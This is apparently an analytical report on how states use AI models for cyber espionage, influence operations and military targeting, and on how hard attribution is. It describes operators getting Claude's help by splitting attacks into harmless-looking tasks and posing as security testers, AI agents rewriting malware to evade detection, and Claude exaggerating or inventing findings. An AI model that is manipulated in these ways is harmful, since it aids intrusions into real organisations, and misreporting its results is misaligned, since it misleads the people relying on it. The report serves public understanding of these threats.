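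The operators chose the targets, and their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then looked for weaknesses, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value, while the operators approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

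Security researchers soon complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other defenders need to look for the same intruders. The company also named no victims and claimed "high confidence" in the link to the Chinese government without giving evidence for it. It first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Critics added that the attackers had mostly used free, well-known tools, and that Anthropic, which promotes Claude for cyber defence, stood to gain from the story. China's foreign ministry replied that China opposes hacking.

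These objections weaken the attribution more than the account of the attack. Anthropic could read the operators' instructions and Claude's answers, so it can reliably describe what the model did, but those records may not show who employed the operators. By September 2026 the company itself referred to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is a safer description.

### Espionage cases from 2026

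The strongest newer case concerns Russia. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group attacked more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence bodies and think tanks. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and rewrote any that was detected.

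Anthropic found that the group's activity was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) called the campaign "suspected Russia-linked". Outsiders can check this case better than the GTG-1002 case, because Anthropic published technical indicators and Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods in July.

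Another operator used Claude to recruit informants in Syria. The operator wrote in Chinese, knew no Arabic, and wanted people with access to the Uyghur units, which Beijing regards as terrorist groups, in the new Syrian army. Claude compiled profiles from messages in more than 100 WhatsApp groups and drafted messages in the regional dialect. The operator offered some people money and singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Only the Chinese authorities could put pressure on those relatives, which supports Anthropic's view that the operation served the Chinese state. Anthropic also judges, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor and not a state security officer.

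Hackers can also use models from countries other than their own and the United States. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that used an open-weight Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba to generate its commands. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group within Russian military intelligence.

### American capabilities, seen from Beijing

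In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in a magazine of the country's internet regulator that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, as Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. But he did write that foreign intelligence agencies were using AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information, according to The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*.

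Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that Chen's top concerns were "public-opinion wars" and "cognitive warfare" waged with deepfakes and social media bots. Americans have similar fears about China. Chen runs a spy agency and wants the Party to control the technology more tightly, so he has his own reasons to stress a foreign threat. The article is good evidence of what Beijing fears, but it gives no incident that an outsider could check.

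Other public evidence of American offensive work is mainly about funding and contracts. Congress set aside $1 billion in 2025 for offensive cyber operations in support of the military command that covers China. That November, Forbes reported that US Cyber Command had signed a contract worth up to $12.6 million with Twenty, a start-up that advertises automated operations against hundreds of targets at once. Journalists have also traced earlier sabotage of a rival to the American and Israeli governments. The Stuxnet malware, which did not use AI, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010.

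There is no well-documented public case of American agencies using a frontier model to break into Chinese networks. This is only weak evidence that they haven't done so, because American companies don't publish reports on their own government's secret work. The break-ins by American laboratories' own agents in 2026 aren't examples of state use, since no government ordered them.

### Influence operations and their audiences

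A language model can write thousands of posts in a day, but propaganda has an effect only if real people see it and then think or act differently. Researchers rarely measure this effect and often use the Breakout Scale instead, which rates how far material spreads, from category one (a single community on one platform) to category six. In May 2024, OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns described five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel and rated none of them above category two.

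OpenAI's later reports show more of the work behind such campaigns. According to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025), users linked to China used ChatGPT to work out how to schedule posts for the most engagement and asked for code to collect profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky. They also had it draft internal documents, including an essay about Xi Jinping's teachings.

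The table compares the output of four operations with what outsiders know about their audiences. The second operation was a commercial business with no known government sponsor, but it shows that a large output can achieve little.

| Operation | Output | Known audience |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts, articles and posts | Category four; number of listeners unknown |
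| French advertising firm's network | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 false news sites | Little visible engagement |
| Pravda network | About 3.6 million articles a year | About 1,000 visitors a month to its main English site |
| Pro-American network on Twitter | Almost 300,000 tweets from 146 accounts | A handful of likes or retweets for most posts |

The radio operation in the Central African Republic reached people because it already had a station, which investigators cited by Anthropic say the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner created and funded in 2017. Anthropic found a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, using Claude to write pro-Russian scripts and staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude helped a small staff produce more, but it refused when asked to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them.

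The Pravda network's websites automatically translate and republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. Viginum, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to a web company in Crimea. Because few people visit the sites, some researchers suspect they are meant for the software that collects text for AI models. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. In August a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited the network, mostly when better sources were scarce. NewsGuard's figure is probably higher partly because it asked about false claims it had already found on the network.

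The best-documented Chinese case is GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded in 2010 by an institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes a 399-page leak, which *The New York Times* first reported in August 2025. The documents promote a propaganda system called GoPro. *The GoLaxy Documents*, an archive from Vanderbilt's Institute of National Security, explains how the company collects data, builds profiles of individuals and spreads AI-generated propaganda. The profiles covered 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 political figures.

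Researchers told Defense One (2025) that GoLaxy had run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, and that the documents showed it working with intelligence, Party and military bodies. There was no public confirmation that the government directly controlled the company. Firstpost, reporting on GoLaxy's collection of data about Americans, added that nobody had yet observed a direct campaign. *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), published by the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, places GoLaxy among several for-profit firms that help the Communist Party influence opinion abroad. Such firms have a reason to exaggerate in documents written for customers, so the documents are better evidence of what officials might buy than of what GoLaxy achieved.

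The American network in the table used some AI-generated faces but predates ChatGPT. Stanford University and the research company Graphika described it in August 2022, and Meta later linked related accounts on its platforms to people associated with the US military. In October 2024 The Intercept published a request from American special operations forces for technology to create convincing online personas with video and audio. The Chinese military has made very similar requests.

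### What the Chinese military is trying to buy

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for systems that would predict political tension from news and social media, and others were for help with finding submarines or tracking satellites. One was for simultaneous control of more than 80 aircraft over distances of more than 200 miles. Another described a library of material in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. The PLA also wanted some equipment for use inside China, including portable deepfake equipment for Tibet.

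Many armies want software that helps commanders make decisions, but according to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA also hopes it will make up for what the PLA sees as weaknesses among its officers. This matters for control as well as deliberate use, since an officer given such software because his superiors doubt his judgement may be slow to overrule it.

The requests show what units wanted but not whether they got it. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. The study covers only public documents, which are no longer online, so readers can't easily check the quotations. Contract awards are somewhat stronger evidence. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published the study, has separately counted 2,857 AI-related PLA contract awards to 1,560 organisations in the same two years.

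Several groups have found that the PLA is turning to DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, report from procurement documents that the PLA is adopting DeepSeek's models and that its experts envisage using them throughout the chain of command, communications and intelligence. A Reuters investigation, published by NDTV as *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, found signs of DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 and of Alibaba's Qwen in one. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau's publisher had seen. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also reports requests for models from iFlytek and others. The paper advocates limiting China's access to compute, but its finding is consistent with the other evidence. The security company Recorded Future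 judges in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA has likely bought generative AI for intelligence work.

None of this shows that DeepSeek helped the PLA. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a defence contractor can adapt one without contacting the company. The same is true of American open-weight models. In 2024, Chinese researchers with links to the PLA described a military intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama.

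Some Chinese weapons researchers have also used Claude. One, whom Anthropic linked to institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, built software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. Midway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. This is unusually direct evidence of a possible foreign target, but a simulation does not show that anyone ordered an attack, and Anthropic does not report that any military unit received the software.

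### Use in war

Russia's documented battlefield use of AI mostly involves drones. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that could find and select targets on its own using a small computer with an Nvidia chip. Ukraine has an interest in publicising foreign chips in Russian weapons, but it can also examine the wreckage. The drone relies on image recognition, which requires far less capable AI than a frontier model. Ukraine uses similar technology in its own drones.

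Anthropic found that a small group in Russia had used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The group trained an image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage, included "person" among the possible targets, and designed the drones to detonate without a human decision. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. Anthropic believes they were freelancers and could not verify their claims that the defence ministry and other state bodies funded them.

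The clearest reports of a frontier model being used in combat concern the United States. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude, through a partnership with Palantir, in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. How they used it remains unclear. The newspaper later reported that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the attack on Iran. The attack began on 28 February, hours after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

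*The Washington Post* reported in March that a targeting system containing Claude had suggested and ranked hundreds of Iranian targets. The report relied heavily on unnamed sources. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that month that his forces were using advanced AI tools to sort through data, but said that people always made the final decision on what to strike. According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement would require little more than the practice Cooper described.

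Chen wrote that American use of AI in the war had shown a fundamental change in warfare, according to a report in *The Guardian* relayed by *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea* (Dima, 2026). Chen expects the initiative to go to the state whose algorithms find and identify targets more precisely. A Chinese officer can now cite American practice to justify the systems the PLA wants, just as American officials cite the PLA to justify theirs.

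### Who can tell which state is responsible

Investigators see different parts of an operation. The company that runs a model sees the account, the connection and, unless a customer has arranged otherwise, the text of the requests. Victims see the intrusion, and security firms compare its traces with earlier attacks. Intelligence agencies may intercept the attackers' messages, but they seldom publish them. Attribution is most convincing when independent investigators make the same findings. In the Russian espionage case, for example, Anthropic recognised a method that Microsoft had described separately.

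A detailed record of a group's actions does not always show who sponsored it. Anthropic traced another campaign to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. One was applying for an offensive cyber job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about 50 organisations, scanned foreign government networks and automatically collected public documents on the US military. This activity matches the interests of Chinese intelligence, but the group's hands-on intrusions concentrated on victims inside China. The operators could have been contractors, or students building a portfolio to sell. Anthropic calls the work espionage but does not name a government sponsor.

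Investigators used to treat a skilled attack as a sign of state backing, but Anthropic thinks this no longer works. In spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. A government could hide its role by hiring amateurs or imitating them.

Companies also miss attackers who do not use their services. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid this kind of monitoring. Investigators must then rely on the traces an attack leaves, which may not show whether the attackers used AI.

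Relying on company disclosures can badly distort comparisons between countries. Suppose two states each run 100 AI-assisted operations. One uses American commercial models for 80 of them and the other for 20, and the companies detect half of those operations. The public would learn of 40 operations by the first state and ten by the second, although both were equally active. A state that moved all its work to its own computers would appear to have stopped.

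The US government is absent from these reports for a different reason. American companies report on users who break their rules, while the Pentagon is a customer with a contract. The public therefore learned of Claude's use in Venezuela and Iran from journalists. No Chinese developer has published a comparable series of reports on state misuse of its models, so the PLA's use of DeepSeek is known mainly from tenders.

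Using another country's model also exposes the user. Dima reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot of passing its customers' requests to Claude, including Chinese military surveillance images. If the accusation is true, an American company may have received Chinese secrets from people who thought they were using a Chinese product.

### What the cases say about AGI programmes

In most of these cases, officials or hackers used AI built for other customers. GTG-1002 used an American company's programming tool, and hackers linked to Russian military intelligence used a Chinese open-weight model. The PLA has sought DeepSeek's general-purpose models, and American forces used a model that Anthropic also sells to businesses. The cases show that states on all sides use the AI available to them against foreign rivals, but they do not show that Beijing, Washington or Moscow supports AGI research for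 that purpose.

A benign purpose would offer limited protection, however. A government that supported AGI for science or economic growth would still have spies and soldiers who wanted to use it, and there is no evidence in this record that it would refuse them all. Governments also have a security reason to want their own models, because a foreign supplier can read their requests or cut them off. Chen concludes that China must have "independent control of key core technologies".

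AGI would probably increase the danger more in some fields than in others, and present cases give the most cause for concern in cyber espionage. Hackers are short of skilled labour, and the hackers in the GTG-1002 campaign lost time checking Claude's false claims. A more capable and reliable system would remove both limits. Propagandists already produce far more text than anyone reads, so a system that wrote better would help them only if it also found them an audience or persuaded people much more effectively.
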